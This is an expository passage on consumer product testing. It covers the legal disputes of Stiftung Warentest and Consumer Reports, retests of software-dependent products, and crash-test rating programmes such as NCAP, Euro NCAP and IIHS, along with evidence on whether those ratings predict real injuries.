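A tester who meets these conditions has wide discretion in choosing methods and products and in presenting the results. To win, a manufacturer has to show something like deliberate distortion, a one-sided choice of products, or a method that nobody could reasonably defend. It is not enough to show that another method would have been better, or even that the result was wrong.

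This is hard on a company that loses sales because of a tester's honest mistake. The court reasoned that every test involves dozens of choices, that the maker of a badly graded product can attack any of them, and that nobody would run comparative tests if such attacks succeeded. It also relied on the foundation's orderly procedure, so the advisory group and the prior notice help to justify the foundation's discretion.

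Later courts followed this approach. In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against the garden equipment maker AL-KO, whose compost shredder the foundation had rated "poor" overall because it was "poor" on safety. The court held that the foundation may demand more than an official technical standard does, because the private institute that writes those standards has no public authority. In 1998 a Berlin court allowed the foundation to be stricter than the law in a test of diet products, as long as readers could see why. The Munich regional court still applied the 1975 conditions in LG München I (2023).

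Stiftung Warentest usually wins when companies challenge its tests in court, largely because German courts classify the tests as opinion. According to lecture notes from the Universität Greifswald (2026), the courts usually look at the overall impression of a test report and treat it as a value judgment, because companies mostly attack the grade and seldom a particular false fact. German courts then weigh the foundation's freedom of expression against the company's right to carry on its business undisturbed, whereas American courts start from defamation law.

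A German ministry could not have used the same free-expression defence against a company, because constitutional rights protect private people and organisations from the state. A ministry's warning also carries official authority, which makes it harder for the company to get its own side heard. Being private therefore protects the foundation in court as well as from ministers.

### Ritter Sport and the limits of opinion

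In its 2011 summary, BDI advised companies that suing the foundation was rarely worthwhile. False statements of fact were unlawful, but BDI thought they would occur very rarely or never, because the courts regarded test results as opinions. Two years later the foundation lost a case over a statement of fact.

In late 2013 *test* published a comparison of hazelnut chocolate and graded the bar from Ritter Sport, a well-known German brand, "poor" because of its label. The label declared a natural flavouring, but the foundation reported that the flavouring, a vanilla-scented substance called piperonal, was artificial. Ritter Sport denied this and went to court. In January 2014 the regional court in Munich barred the foundation from repeating the statement, and the higher court there upheld the ban in September. The foundation had to withdraw the issue.

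A laboratory can detect piperonal in chocolate, but that does not show how the piperonal was made. The foundation had inferred the answer, and the courts objected because it gave readers the impression that it had established it. The foundation had wide discretion over how severely to mark down a misleading label, but this did not extend to claiming something about a manufacturing process without direct evidence. It might have stayed within the law by reporting what it had measured and explaining why it doubted the label.

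Besides the withdrawal of the magazine, the affair brought nine months of news coverage, and the headlines seem to have reduced people's trust in the foundation's label.

### Liability for a withdrawn rating

Ritter Sport had asked for a ban, while Pyrexx, a manufacturer of smoke detectors, wanted compensation. The foundation had graded Pyrexx's detector "poor" in 2020 and withdrew the grade years later because the test conditions had been unsuitable and put the product at a disadvantage. By then Pyrexx had lost sales. In a ruling reported in April 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt am Main found the foundation liable in principle for the consequences. The liability covers the foundation's own misconduct but not errors by the outside laboratory, according to *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026), a commentary in the security industry publication Euro Security.

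The ruling is new in that Stiftung Warentest may have to pay damages. BDI noted in 2011 that no final judgment had ever ordered the foundation to do so. Euro Security welcomes the ruling as a turning point and argues that a "poor" rating for a safety device works as a ban on selling it, but it overstates the legal novelty. The 1975 judgment never protected a test whose method nobody could defend, and unsuitable test conditions can make a method indefensible.

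The limit on liability keeps product testing affordable, because the foundation cannot watch every measurement in someone else's laboratory. But it could leave a manufacturer able to sue only the laboratory, with which it has no contract. The limit also makes it important to tell the two kinds of error apart. If the foundation specified the wrong conditions, the error is plainly its own. If the laboratory set up the right conditions badly, the foundation's responsibility might depend on whether it should have noticed, for instance because the manufacturer objected to the figures before publication.

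The law also gives testers who worry about damages a reason to be lenient with doubtful products. An unfairly bad grade can now lead to damages, but the Federal Court of Justice held in the ski-binding case that a company cannot complain because the foundation was too generous to its competitors. For a smoke detector, an undeservedly good grade is the more dangerous mistake, since a family might rely on an alarm that does not go off.

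### What manufacturers do with the grades

The main research on how German companies respond to the tests is old. Raffée and Fritz (1984), in *The effects of comparative product testing on industry and trade*, concluded that the tests substantially influenced how West German manufacturers and retailers behaved in the market, and very probably also affected the structure and performance of markets. They saw great potential in comparative testing as an instrument of both consumer policy and competition policy.

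Raffée and Fritz also found some evidence that the tests harmed consumers or competition, and believed that better test procedures could prevent most of this harm. The foundation's selection rules could harm competition, for example, because they favour products with a large market share and national distribution. A small regional manufacturer may never have its product tested, however good it is. If shops then stock what the foundation recommends, companies that were already strong gain a further advantage.

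Shops are probably an important part of the effect. BDI reports that retailers consider the grades when deciding what to buy, so a badly graded product can disappear from the shelves before most shoppers have read the test. In its legal summary, BDI adds that a good grade can raise sales and that a bad one often reduces them or damages the brand. It gives no figures, and as an industry federation it has some interest in stressing the harm. Its advice to its members is better evidence, because wrong advice would harm them. It tells them that the public will believe the foundation sooner than a manufacturer defending itself, and that working towards a better result in the next test often makes more economic sense than suing.

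A company can get a better result by improving its product or by designing to the test. Companies have the protocol and the basis for grading, so they know which properties count. When the foundation requires more than the official technical standards do, BDI advises its experts to push for adding the extra requirements to those standards as soon as possible. If they succeed, the requirements would apply to every manufacturer that follows the standard, including those whose products the foundation never tested.

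### The test seal

Manufacturers advertise good grades. After the foundation tested ovens for its January 2026 issue, the appliance maker BSH announced that its ovens had the best marks for baking. BSH's test-winning oven and those from two of its other brands had 1.8, and its remaining two ovens had 1.9. BDI notes that the foundation calculates its overall grades without allowing for measurement tolerances. A gap of 0.1 may therefore mean very little, even though grades with a decimal place can lead shoppers to see a difference.

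Unlike the National Bureau of Standards, the foundation lets companies use its name in advertisements, but it controls how. Since 2013 it has required them to buy a licence to use its logo, to prevent misuse such as putting an old grade on a new model.

Trade mark law makes the licence enforceable. The labels of the main German testing organisations are registered marks, and Taylor Wessing's *No advertising without license rules the German Federal Court of Justice* (2020) reports that companies may use the well-known ones only under a licence. An advertiser must also make the source of the result easy to find, and may use the result to advertise only the product tested, not a nearly identical one. The law firm explains that a label's owner needs this control to protect the label's reputation.

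Grades also go out of date. On 16 December 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by a publisher, that a manufacturer may not keep using a test logo once a newer test with changed criteria is available. MTR Rechtsanwälte's *BGH awards damages for test seal trademark infringement* (2022) notes that the trademark owner may be entitled to damages.

The licence fees create a conflict of interest because only companies with good grades want the logo, so the foundation could sell more licences by grading more generously. The anonymous purchases, the written protocol and the foundation's need to keep readers who pay for honest results all reduce that risk.

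## Consumer Reports: retests, retractions and lawsuits

Stiftung Warentest sells manufacturers the right to advertise its grades, but its best-known American counterpart, Consumer Reports, forbids companies to quote its ratings in advertisements without written permission. The organisation was founded in 1936 as Consumers Union and now uses the name of its magazine. Consumer Reports (2014) reported having more than 50 laboratories, a car testing centre and over 8 million subscribers. It buys the products it tests and accepts no advertising. It also writes its own test protocols, and for decades it limited its contact with government and industry while writing them, a policy that contributed to a serious error in 2007.

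### The infant seat test

American law required infant car seats to pass a frontal crash test at 30 mph but no side-impact test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, tested most new cars in harder crashes, at 35 mph from the front and 38 mph from the side. Consumer Reports hired an outside laboratory, Calspan, to test 12 infant seats in crashes meant to be as severe as NHTSA's. Consumer Reports (2007) announced that most of the seats had "failed disastrously". Eight failed the side test, and four of these flew out of their bases. The magazine recommended only two of the 12.

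In the government's side test, a barrier hits the car at 38 mph. A stationary car of the same weight that moves off together with the barrier would reach 19 mph, because momentum is conserved (38 × m = 2m × v). In the laboratory, technicians strap the seat to a sled that stands in for the struck car, so the sled should have reached about 18 or 19 mph, as a crash-test specialist told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2007). Calspan ran it at about twice that speed. Energy rises with the square of speed, so each seat and dummy had about four times the intended energy. NHTSA's head, Nicole Nason, compared the result to a car being hit at 70 to 80 mph.

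Consumer Reports had shown NHTSA its crash videos in December 2006. The Safety Record's *How Consumer's Union Shocking Child Seat Tests Forced the Recall* cites former staff who said the officials asked few questions. The magazine released its findings on 4 January 2007, and about 100 anxious parents contacted the agency that night. NHTSA then bought 11 of the 12 seats, all it could find, and repeated the side test as Consumer Reports had described it. In KPBS's *'Consumer Reports' Retracts Car-Seat Critique* (2007), Nason said the results were very different. The seats stayed in their bases in the agency's tests.

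According to Consumer Reports' withdrawal statement (2007), NHTSA's information arrived on Tuesday night and Wednesday morning. The magazine withdrew the whole report that Thursday, 18 January, two weeks after publication, and wrote to nearly six million subscribers to apologise.

Two outside experts, one a former NHTSA research director, traced the error to a misunderstanding between the magazine and the laboratory. The misunderstanding lasted throughout the project because few outsiders had seen the design. In its response, reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007), the organisation promised to consult outside experts on major new protocols, tell readers whenever it used an outside laboratory, and examine more closely any finding that conflicted with real-world data. Where appropriate, it would also hire a specialist to check the laboratory's work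 or repeat the test elsewhere.

But Consumer Reports' president, Jim Guest, told the Associated Press that it still did not have to share final protocols or results in advance (Fitzgerald, 2007, *Consumer Reports vows to do better*). Stiftung Warentest sends suppliers both. Seat manufacturers run sled tests themselves, so if Consumer Reports had sent them its measurements, one might well have noticed that the sled was moving at 38 mph.

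The magazine also stopped testing seats in side impacts. Its retest, published in June 2007, repeated only the federal frontal test, and every seat passed. The current protocol, introduced in 2014 after two and a half years of work and a review by an outside specialist, describes only a frontal crash. Side impacts were worth testing, since they had accounted for 151 of the 572 infant deaths in American traffic accidents from 2001 to 2005.

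### The seat that did come off its base

The Evenflo Discovery was one of the worst performers in the withdrawn report. Consumer Reports had rated the seat "Not Acceptable" and asked for a recall. Evenflo said it was absolutely confident in the seat, and NHTSA publicly defended it. Consumer Reports dropped the rating and the recall request after regulators disputed how it had applied the federal standard to that seat.

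In February 2007, however, NHTSA began putting child seats in the cars it was already using in side-impact crash tests. It ran 38 such tests over eight months. The carrier separated from its base in four of them, all involving the Discovery. It happened again in December, while Evenflo's representatives were watching. On 1 February 2008 Evenflo recalled about 1.1 million seats and offered owners a free strap to hold the carrier down. In its letter to owners, Evenflo (2008) called this a precaution and said the seats met every government standard.

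This only partly vindicates Consumer Reports. A test at double the intended speed will break many seats, and some of those will have a real weakness. The side test did not distinguish the Discovery from the other seven seats that failed it. The Discovery was the only one that also failed when the magazine ran the federal test at 30 mph, but that was a frontal test, and regulators disputed the result. NHTSA's sled test was also misleading, because the Discovery had passed it at the correct speed before failing in actual cars. The agency denied that the magazine's work had prompted the new tests. Safety Research & Strategies' *Evenflo Discovery Recalled One Year After Consumers Union Urges Its Removal* casts doubt on this, since the tests began a month after the controversy and used nearly the same list of seats.

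### Results that belonged to one version

The infant seats did not change between the January test and NHTSA's repeat, but a product that runs on software can change after it is tested, so a correct result can go out of date within days.

In December 2016 Consumer Reports declined to recommend Apple's new MacBook Pro laptops, the first in that line it had not recommended. It had bought three models at a shop and measured how long each could load web pages on one charge. Fortune (2016) reported that one model ran for 16 hours in the first trial, 12.75 in the second and 3.75 in the third. The average of those trials is 10.8 hours, slightly more than the 10 hours Apple advertised, so publishing only the average would have hidden the fault.

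Consumer Reports had contacted Apple before publishing and sent it diagnostic data afterwards. Apple found that the testers had switched off the browser's cache, which stores pages so that the browser doesn't have to download them again. This setting triggered a bug that drained the battery. In a statement printed in MacRumors' *Consumer Reports Retesting MacBook Pro Battery Life* (2017), Apple objected that customers do not use the setting. Consumer Reports replied that it turns off the cache on every laptop so that each machine does the same work. With the cache on, all three laptops had consistently long battery life.

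Both sides had a point, since the setting was unusual but the bug was real. Apple fixed the bug in an update of 9 January 2017, and Consumer Reports repeated the test with the same protocol and recommended all three machines that week. It could not say whether the fix would help the many owners who had complained of short battery life, most of whom had presumably never changed the setting.

The Tesla Model 3 had a fault that mattered more to ordinary users. In May 2018 Consumer Reports found that the car needed 152 feet to stop from 60 mph, 7 feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup truck. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the magazine's head of car testing about the result. According to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 braking* (2018), Tesla's engineers blamed the calibration of the braking software. Within days the company sent its cars a correction over the internet. The same car then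 stopped in 133 feet, and Consumer Reports recommended it on 30 May.

| | First test | After the software update |
|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro, 13-inch | 4.5 to 19.5 hours | 18.75 hours on average |
| MacBook Pro, 13-inch with Touch Bar | 3.75 to 16 hours | 15.25 hours on average |
| MacBook Pro, 15-inch with Touch Bar | 8 to 18.5 hours | 17.25 hours on average |
| Tesla Model 3, stopping from 60 mph | 152 feet | 133 feet |

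The later battery figures come from MacRumors' *Consumer Reports Reverses Course, Recommends MacBook Pro Following New Testing* (2017). They are far above Apple's claim of 10 hours, which suggests that Consumer Reports' protocol is gentler than ordinary use. The figures are useful for comparing laptops, but they don't reliably predict how long a particular owner's battery will last.

A result of this kind applies only to one version of a product in one configuration. The figure of 3.75 hours for the MacBook Pro's battery life came from one trial, on a particular version of the operating system, with the cache off. A tester therefore has to publish the version and settings along with the figure, and then decide how long to keep retesting. Consumer Reports retests when a company fixes a significant problem. This is fair to the company, but it can miss updates that make a well-rated product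 worse, because manufacturers have no reason to announce them.

### When a false statement is protected

American courts, like German ones, allow product testers some errors, but under a different rule. The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a public official who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice". This means that the publisher knew the statement was false, or seriously doubted it and published anyway, whether or not there was any ill will. The proof must be clear and convincing, and carelessness is not enough. The Court later extended the rule to public figures, and lower courts have applied it to well-known manufacturers.

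*Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) tested the rule on a product review. In 1970 the magazine had reported that the sound of individual instruments through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued, and the trial judge found that the statement was false because the listeners had heard the sound move along the wall between the two speakers. The engineer responsible testified that by "about the room" he had meant along the wall. The judge did not believe him, concluded that he must have known the sentence was wrong, and awarded Bose about $115,000.

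An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by six votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote that the engineer had chosen inaccurate words for something hard to describe, and that his refusal to admit the mistake in court years later did not prove he had known of it when he wrote. The Court also told appeal judges to examine the evidence of actual malice themselves instead of deferring to the trial court. It did not decide whether the actual malice standard applies to every claim that a review has disparaged a product.

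The case for such a lenient rule is much the same as in the German ski-binding judgment. The magazine covers more than 3,100 products a year, according to a spokesman quoted in Claims Journal (2007), so some errors are certain. If it had to pay damages for each one, it would probably drop warnings about rare dangers first, because they are the hardest to prove. The rule also gives testers a strong reason to correct their errors. Consumer Reports believed its figure of 38 mph in early January 2007, but if it had kept selling the report after NHTSA explained the error, it could no longer have called the mistake honest.

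### The Suzuki Samurai

Disputes are harder to resolve when the manufacturer says the tester wanted the bad result, as Suzuki did with Consumer Reports. In 1988 the magazine rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable" because it tipped up in a test that imitated a swerve around an obstacle, and said that it "easily rolls over in turns". NHTSA declined that year to open a defect investigation. Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine had repeated its criticism in an anniversary issue.

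Suzuki's evidence concerned how the tests were run. Two drivers had taken the Samurai through the original course dozens of times without tipping it. A former employee testified that a senior editor then said he would find someone to roll the car if the testers could not. The organisation's technical director drove the car next and, after several runs, got two wheels off the ground. The staff then laid out a tighter course, and the Samurai tipped again. Suzuki alleged that Consumers Union had altered the course until it got the result it wanted. Consumers Union answered that the first tip-up had revealed a real danger, which it had a duty to examine, and that competing vehicles had stayed upright on the new course.

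A trial judge dismissed the case in 2000. The federal appeals court for the western states revived it in 2002, holding that a jury could find actual malice if it believed the testers had rigged the test. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented when the court refused to rehear the case. He argued that the magazine had openly described its methods, and that consumer ratings could not survive if a manufacturer could force a trial anyway. The two sides settled in 2004, before any jury had decided whether the test was rigged, and neither paid the other. Consumers Union said it had never meant that the Samurai easily rolls over in routine driving.

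Changing a protocol partway through can be honest. To find out whether a vehicle can tip over at all, it makes sense to try harder after a near miss, much as testers evaluating an AI's capabilities keep looking for ways to draw out an ability. But the result then shows only that the vehicle can tip, whereas "easily" is a claim about how often it would. A fair comparison also requires equal effort with every competitor, including the same number of runs and equally determined drivers. If Consumers Union had written down in advance when it would change the course, Suzuki would have had a much weaker case.

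### How much influence the tests have

The quickest response from a carmaker's head office came in 2010. On 13 April, Consumer Reports gave the Lexus GX 460, a large SUV, a rare "Don't Buy: Safety Risk" warning. When a driver took a bend too fast and lifted off the accelerator, the back slid out until the vehicle was almost sideways before the electronic stability control stopped the slide. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, suspended sales the same day and within a week announced a recall of about 9,400 vehicles to update their stability software. Consumer Reports retested the vehicle and lifted the warning on 7 May.

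Toyota had special reasons to hurry. It had recalled millions of cars over unintended acceleration in the preceding months, and Congress had just questioned its executives. The fix was also cheap, as it was for Apple and Tesla, because each company only had to change software. Tesla was slower when the work was harder, taking several months to deliver the automatic emergency braking it had promised to buyers of two other models.

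These are also the episodes people remember. A handful of famous fixes among thousands of products a year cannot show how manufacturers usually respond to a bad rating. To find that out, someone would have to follow every badly rated product, including those whose makers did nothing, and compare them with similar products the magazine never tested.

The evidence of influence on regulation is weaker still. Consumer Reports notes that the government proposed a stronger child-seat standard the day after the magazine's 1974 report, but a standard takes more than a day to draft, so the proposal must already have been in preparation. Crash testing under that standard became compulsory only in 1981, nine years after the magazine first rated 12 of 15 child seats "Not Acceptable". NHTSA adopted a side-impact test for child seats in 2022, fifteen years after the withdrawn report. Jalopnik's *Car Seat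 Manufacturers Face New Testing Regulations To Keep Kids Safer* reports that the agency postponed the manufacturers' deadline from June 2025 to December 2026.

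## Crash-test ratings in the United States and Europe

NHTSA, the agency that exposed the error in Consumer Reports' infant-seat test, has run crash tests for car buyers since 1979 under the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). Euro NCAP, an association of governments, motoring clubs, consumer bodies and insurers, has published ratings since 1997. American insurers pay for a third programme at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Police record what happens to people in real crashes, so researchers can check whether a good rating means fewer deaths and injuries, which they can do for few other product tests.

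### Choosing which crash to run

NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) explains that the agency set up its programme in response to a 1972 consumer information law. NHTSA adapted the frontal crash test in the federal safety standard, raising the speed from 30 mph to 35 mph, which increases the energy of the crash by 36 percent (35² ÷ 30² = 1.36). This choice was fairly easy to defend, because the standard had already established which injuries to measure and set limits for them. A car could still meet the standard and do badly in the faster test.

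Euro NCAP had much less existing law to build on. In the mid-1990s the only compulsory crash test in Europe was a 30 mph frontal impact without dummies, and a car passed or failed on how far its steering wheel moved. Nobody published the results. According to the AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), the European Union was trying to introduce tougher tests while the car industry lobbied to weaken them. The AA, a British motoring club, was a founding member of Euro NCAP, so it is not a neutral source.

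*The European New Car Assessment Programme* (Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) traces the new protocol to a committee of European governments that had studied crash tests since the early 1970s. The British transport department formed Euro NCAP, and Sweden's road administration, the international motoring federation FIA and the consumer group International Testing joined in November 1996. Euro NCAP adopted the committee's procedures, which were also about to become law, and raised the speed of the frontal test.

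In that test, a car hits a block of aluminium honeycomb at 40 mph, with only 40 percent of the car's width striking the block. The block crumples much as the front of another car would. In a second test, a trolley with a similar block hits the driver's door at 30 mph.

The American and European frontal tests expose different weaknesses. A crash across the full width of the car stops it abruptly, which puts great demands on the seat belts. An offset crash concentrates the load on one side, so the passenger compartment is more likely to collapse. European manufacturers responded to the offset test by building stiffer compartments, which raised the forces on the people inside. The AA's *New car safety ratings* reports that Euro NCAP therefore added a full-width test in 2015, with small female dummies in the driver's seat and the back seat.

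The British government appears to have bought the cars for the early tests, since Hansard (1997) contains a parliamentary question about how many it had bought and at what price. Manufacturers later sponsored tests of their own cars. Euro NCAP tested the best-selling version of each model, but manufacturers sold versions with less safety equipment in parts of central and eastern Europe. In 2007 Euro NCAP began to require that the safety equipment on which a rating was based be standard across the European Union, with exceptions that it phased out by 2012.

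### From a dummy to a star

Instruments in the dummy record the deceleration of the head and chest and the load on each thigh bone. Deceleration is measured in g, multiples of the acceleration due to gravity. For the head, engineers calculate the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which depends on both the force of the blow and its duration:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here a is the average deceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in seconds, and engineers choose the interval that gives the highest HIC. A head that slows at an average of 60 g for 0.036 seconds has an HIC of about 1,000, which was the limit in the American standard. The standard also allowed up to 60 g on the chest and 2,250 pounds on each thigh bone.

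Statistical formulas can convert such readings into probabilities of injury, and NHTSA presents its results as one to five stars. Euro NCAP uses points. TRL's *European New Car Assessment Programme (EuroNCAP)* summarises its original protocol, which set limit values for the dummy's readings. Inspectors could then deduct points for hazards that the dummy had happened to miss. By 2000 a car could earn 16 points in the frontal test and 18 in the side tests, and the boundaries between star levels were at 8, 16, 24 and 32 points. A car with 23 points therefore had three stars, and a car with 25 had four.

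### The first European results

Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. The maximum was four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three, and the Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Opel Corsa and Renault Clio got two (Global NCAP, *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, 2017). The Rover 100, one of Britain's top-selling cars, got one.

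Manufacturers attacked the tests, saying that a car would have to be built like a battering ram to pass and that no car could ever earn four stars. The Volvo S40 earned four stars five months later, in July 1997.

Van Ratingen and colleagues, who work for Euro NCAP and its member organisations, cite the Volvo as evidence that manufacturers can respond quickly to new tests. But five months is very little time to redesign a car's structure, so Volvo had probably done most of the work before the first results came out. The S40 disproved the claim that four stars were impossible, but it is weak evidence of whether the ratings were improving cars.

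The best-known story about Euro NCAP is that it drove the Rover 100 off the market. The test result itself is well documented. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* describes how the front of the interior caved in, the steering column cover and then the ignition switch hit the driver dummy's leg, and the dummy's head missed the airbag and struck the pillar beside the windscreen. The car met every legal requirement, and the AA notes that Rover could have kept selling it unchanged until 2003.

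The AA also writes that the car went off sale less than six months later "as a direct result" of Euro NCAP, and What Car? attributes the withdrawal to buyers put off by the test. Neither gives sales figures or a statement from Rover. The explanation is plausible, but the Rover 100 was an update of a 1980 car, so the company had other reasons to drop it. Global NCAP had every reason to celebrate such a success, but its anniversary release describes the single star without mentioning a withdrawal.

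### Do the ratings predict injuries?

Death rates by model are a poor check on a crash test, because they depend heavily on who drives the car. Young men who buy fast cars die more often in them even if the cars are well built. In 1992, Congress asked NHTSA to find out whether its scores predicted real injuries. In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994), the agency's statistician Charles Kahane compared the two cars in the same collision, because it hardly matters which driver had been more careful once the cars have hit each other head-on.

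Kahane found 396 head-on collisions between cars of model years 1979 to 1991 in which both drivers wore seat belts, at least one died, and NHTSA had tested both models or near-identical ones. Even in equally safe cars, a driver's risk of death depends heavily on the car's weight and the driver's age and sex. In fatal collisions between 3,000-pound cars driven by 20-year-old men and 2,500-pound cars driven by 50-year-old women, Kahane's formulas predicted 10.8 times as many deaths among the women. Kahane therefore compared the actual deaths with the number the formulas predicted.

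In 125 of the collisions, one car had recorded more than 56 g on the dummy's chest in NHTSA's test and the other had recorded 56 g or less. In the cars with the high readings, 80 drivers died, against 68.2 predicted. In the other cars, 74 died, against 77.6 predicted. The risk in the better cars was therefore 19 percent lower:

1 − (74 ÷ 77.6) ÷ (80 ÷ 68.2) = 0.19

Head readings alone gave a difference of 14 percent and thigh loads 20 percent. A weighted combination of all the readings gave 26 percent.

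The 26 percent figure is probably a little too high, because Kahane chose the weights that best fitted these same collisions. The 56 g cutoff also gave the largest difference for a sample of about that size. But every method that NHTSA tried showed a statistically significant difference, so the choice of cutoff cannot explain the whole effect. The result for thigh loads is odd, since leg injuries alone seldom kill anyone. Kahane suggested that cars with good safety design tend to do well on every reading. If so, a low thigh load is partly a sign of a carefully designed car, and a manufacturer that only padded the dashboard would improve the score without saving many lives.

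Kahane also cautioned that the results apply to groups of cars and do not guarantee that one model is safer than another. As test scores improved over those model years, drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 20 to 25 percent, but Kahane could not determine how much of the decline NCAP had caused. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, was more critical. Its report *Highway Safety* confirmed a significant link between the scores and death rates but questioned whether the test gave consistent results, and pointed out that a frontal test predicts protection only in frontal crashes.

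The main early study of Euro NCAP, *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002), used a similar design, with Swedish police reports of two-car crashes from 1994 to early 2000. For each group of cars, the study divided the number of drivers who were severely or fatally injured by the number of drivers with such injuries in the cars they collided with. A ratio below 1 means that fewer drivers were severely or fatally injured in that group than in the other cars.

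| Euro NCAP rating | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | Injury ratio | Ratio with the effect of weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than those with two stars or no rating. Some of that difference came from weight, because the three-star cars were on average 190 kilograms heavier than the two-star cars, and each extra 100 kilograms cut the driver's risk by about 7 percent. Three-star cars had a third less risk than two-star cars before adjusting for weight, and 16 percent less after. Four-star cars had 21 percent less risk after the adjustment. A line fitted to the adjusted figures showed risk falling by 12 percent with each additional star.

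The four-star result comes from only 59 crashes. Lie also worked for the Swedish road administration, one of Euro NCAP's founders. The comparison would be misleading if people in highly rated cars wore their seat belts more often, though Lie and Tingvall thought this unlikely. They were more concerned that companies which take safety seriously tend to do well in the tests anyway. A car designed only to score well might get the same stars but protect people less.

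Later studies mostly had similar results. *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* (Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2005) again found a 12 percent lower risk of severe or fatal injury per star, but the risk of death or long-term disability was only 7 percent lower. Like the 2002 study, it found no link between star ratings and the overall risk of injury, which includes mostly minor injuries. The European Commission (2021) cites research in which five-star cars had a 68 percent lower risk of fatal injury than two-star cars and a 23 percent lower risk of serious injury. Some of that difference may be due to the age of the designs, since two-star ratings were more common in the early years.

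*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports a clear trend towards fewer deaths in vehicles with better IIHS ratings. However, death rates for vehicles rated "acceptable" or "marginal" did not always fall between those for vehicles rated "good" and "poor". Not every study of Euro NCAP has found a significant link between its ratings and deaths or severe injuries. The evidence is good enough to justify preferring a four-star car to a two-star car of similar size and age, but it does not support fine distinctions.

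It is even harder to say how many lives the ratings have saved. In its release, Global NCAP credits Euro NCAP's tests with helping to save more than 78,000 lives, but according to the footnote, that figure is an estimate of all the car occupant deaths prevented in Europe between 1998 and 2015. Tougher crash laws also took effect in those years. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV considers Euro NCAP's net effect hard to quantify.

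### The side that nobody tested

In a frontal crash test, the dummy's knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard. Manufacturers knew where these were and generally kept them free of hard parts. In real crashes, people's knees can hit almost any part of the dashboard within reach, and Euro NCAP's inspectors often found dangerous structures just outside the tested spots, especially around the steering column. Euro NCAP therefore inspects the whole area that knees could hit and deducts points for hazards.

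In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which a vehicle travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier with 25 percent of its width, on the driver's side. This imitates a crash in which the front corner hits a tree or pole, so most of the front crash structure misses it. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a "good" rating.

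IIHS next took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a "good" rating in this test. Three others would have been "acceptable", two "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4 "poor". The RAV4's structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver's-side test, and its door came open. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

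Visual inspection would not have caught every case. The RAV4 and the Rogue had visibly different structures on each side, but the Subaru Forester looked symmetrical and would still have been rated only "marginal". A manufacturer can strengthen one side with a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal.

A single crash per vehicle is weak evidence about any one model, and IIHS accepted that normal variation could explain the small differences in two of the seven. Cars are also slightly asymmetrical, because the mounts for the steering wheel and pedals stiffen the driver's side. But when IIHS crashed the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V on the passenger's side in its older test, with 40 percent overlap, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Many models are sold worldwide, and other organisations run that older test on the right-hand side in countries where the driver sits there.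 The large gaps appeared only in the small overlap test, which no other organisation ran and which IIHS had not previously run on the passenger's side.

This is a milder problem than the nursing homes' neglect of unpublished measures. Drivers got better protection, and there is no sign that passengers got less than before. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that would help more vehicles sooner. The cars also didn't behave differently during a test, as some later did in emissions tests. But a buyer who saw "good" would naturally have assumed that it covered both front seats.

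IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating in a later round. These were not the same seven SUVs as in the earlier round, so the two rounds do not measure the improvement exactly, but they suggest that manufacturers could fix the problem once somebody tested for it.

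### Raising the standard on a timetable

A successful rating scheme eventually stops being useful, because nearly every car gets the top score. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* warned that this had happened to the American programme, where ratings were so similar that manufacturers had little incentive to improve. In its next revision, NHTSA kept the 35 mph frontal crash but changed the dummies and the injury criteria, which made it possible to set a stricter standard without designing a new crash.

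Euro NCAP had the same problem. The Renault Laguna became the first five-star car in June 2001, and by 2007 many cars had five stars for protecting adults and press interest was falling. The good scores also drew attention away from pedestrians, whom most cars still protected badly. In 2009 Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings for adults, children and pedestrians with a single one, so a manufacturer could no longer advertise five stars while neglecting people outside the car. Pedestrian scores then rose. Easier scoring may explain some of the rise, since van Ratingen and colleagues mention that Euro NCAP had made the engineering targets more attainable and phased them in gradually.

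Car companies plan models years ahead, so Euro NCAP announces changes in advance. It has published five-year roadmaps and used to update its protocols about every two years. For example, *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness* explains that, from 2023, a car needed a system that monitored the driver directly to get full marks for checking the driver's condition. Euro NCAP (2025) has since moved to a three-year cycle, starting with a 2026 revision that it calls the largest since 2009.

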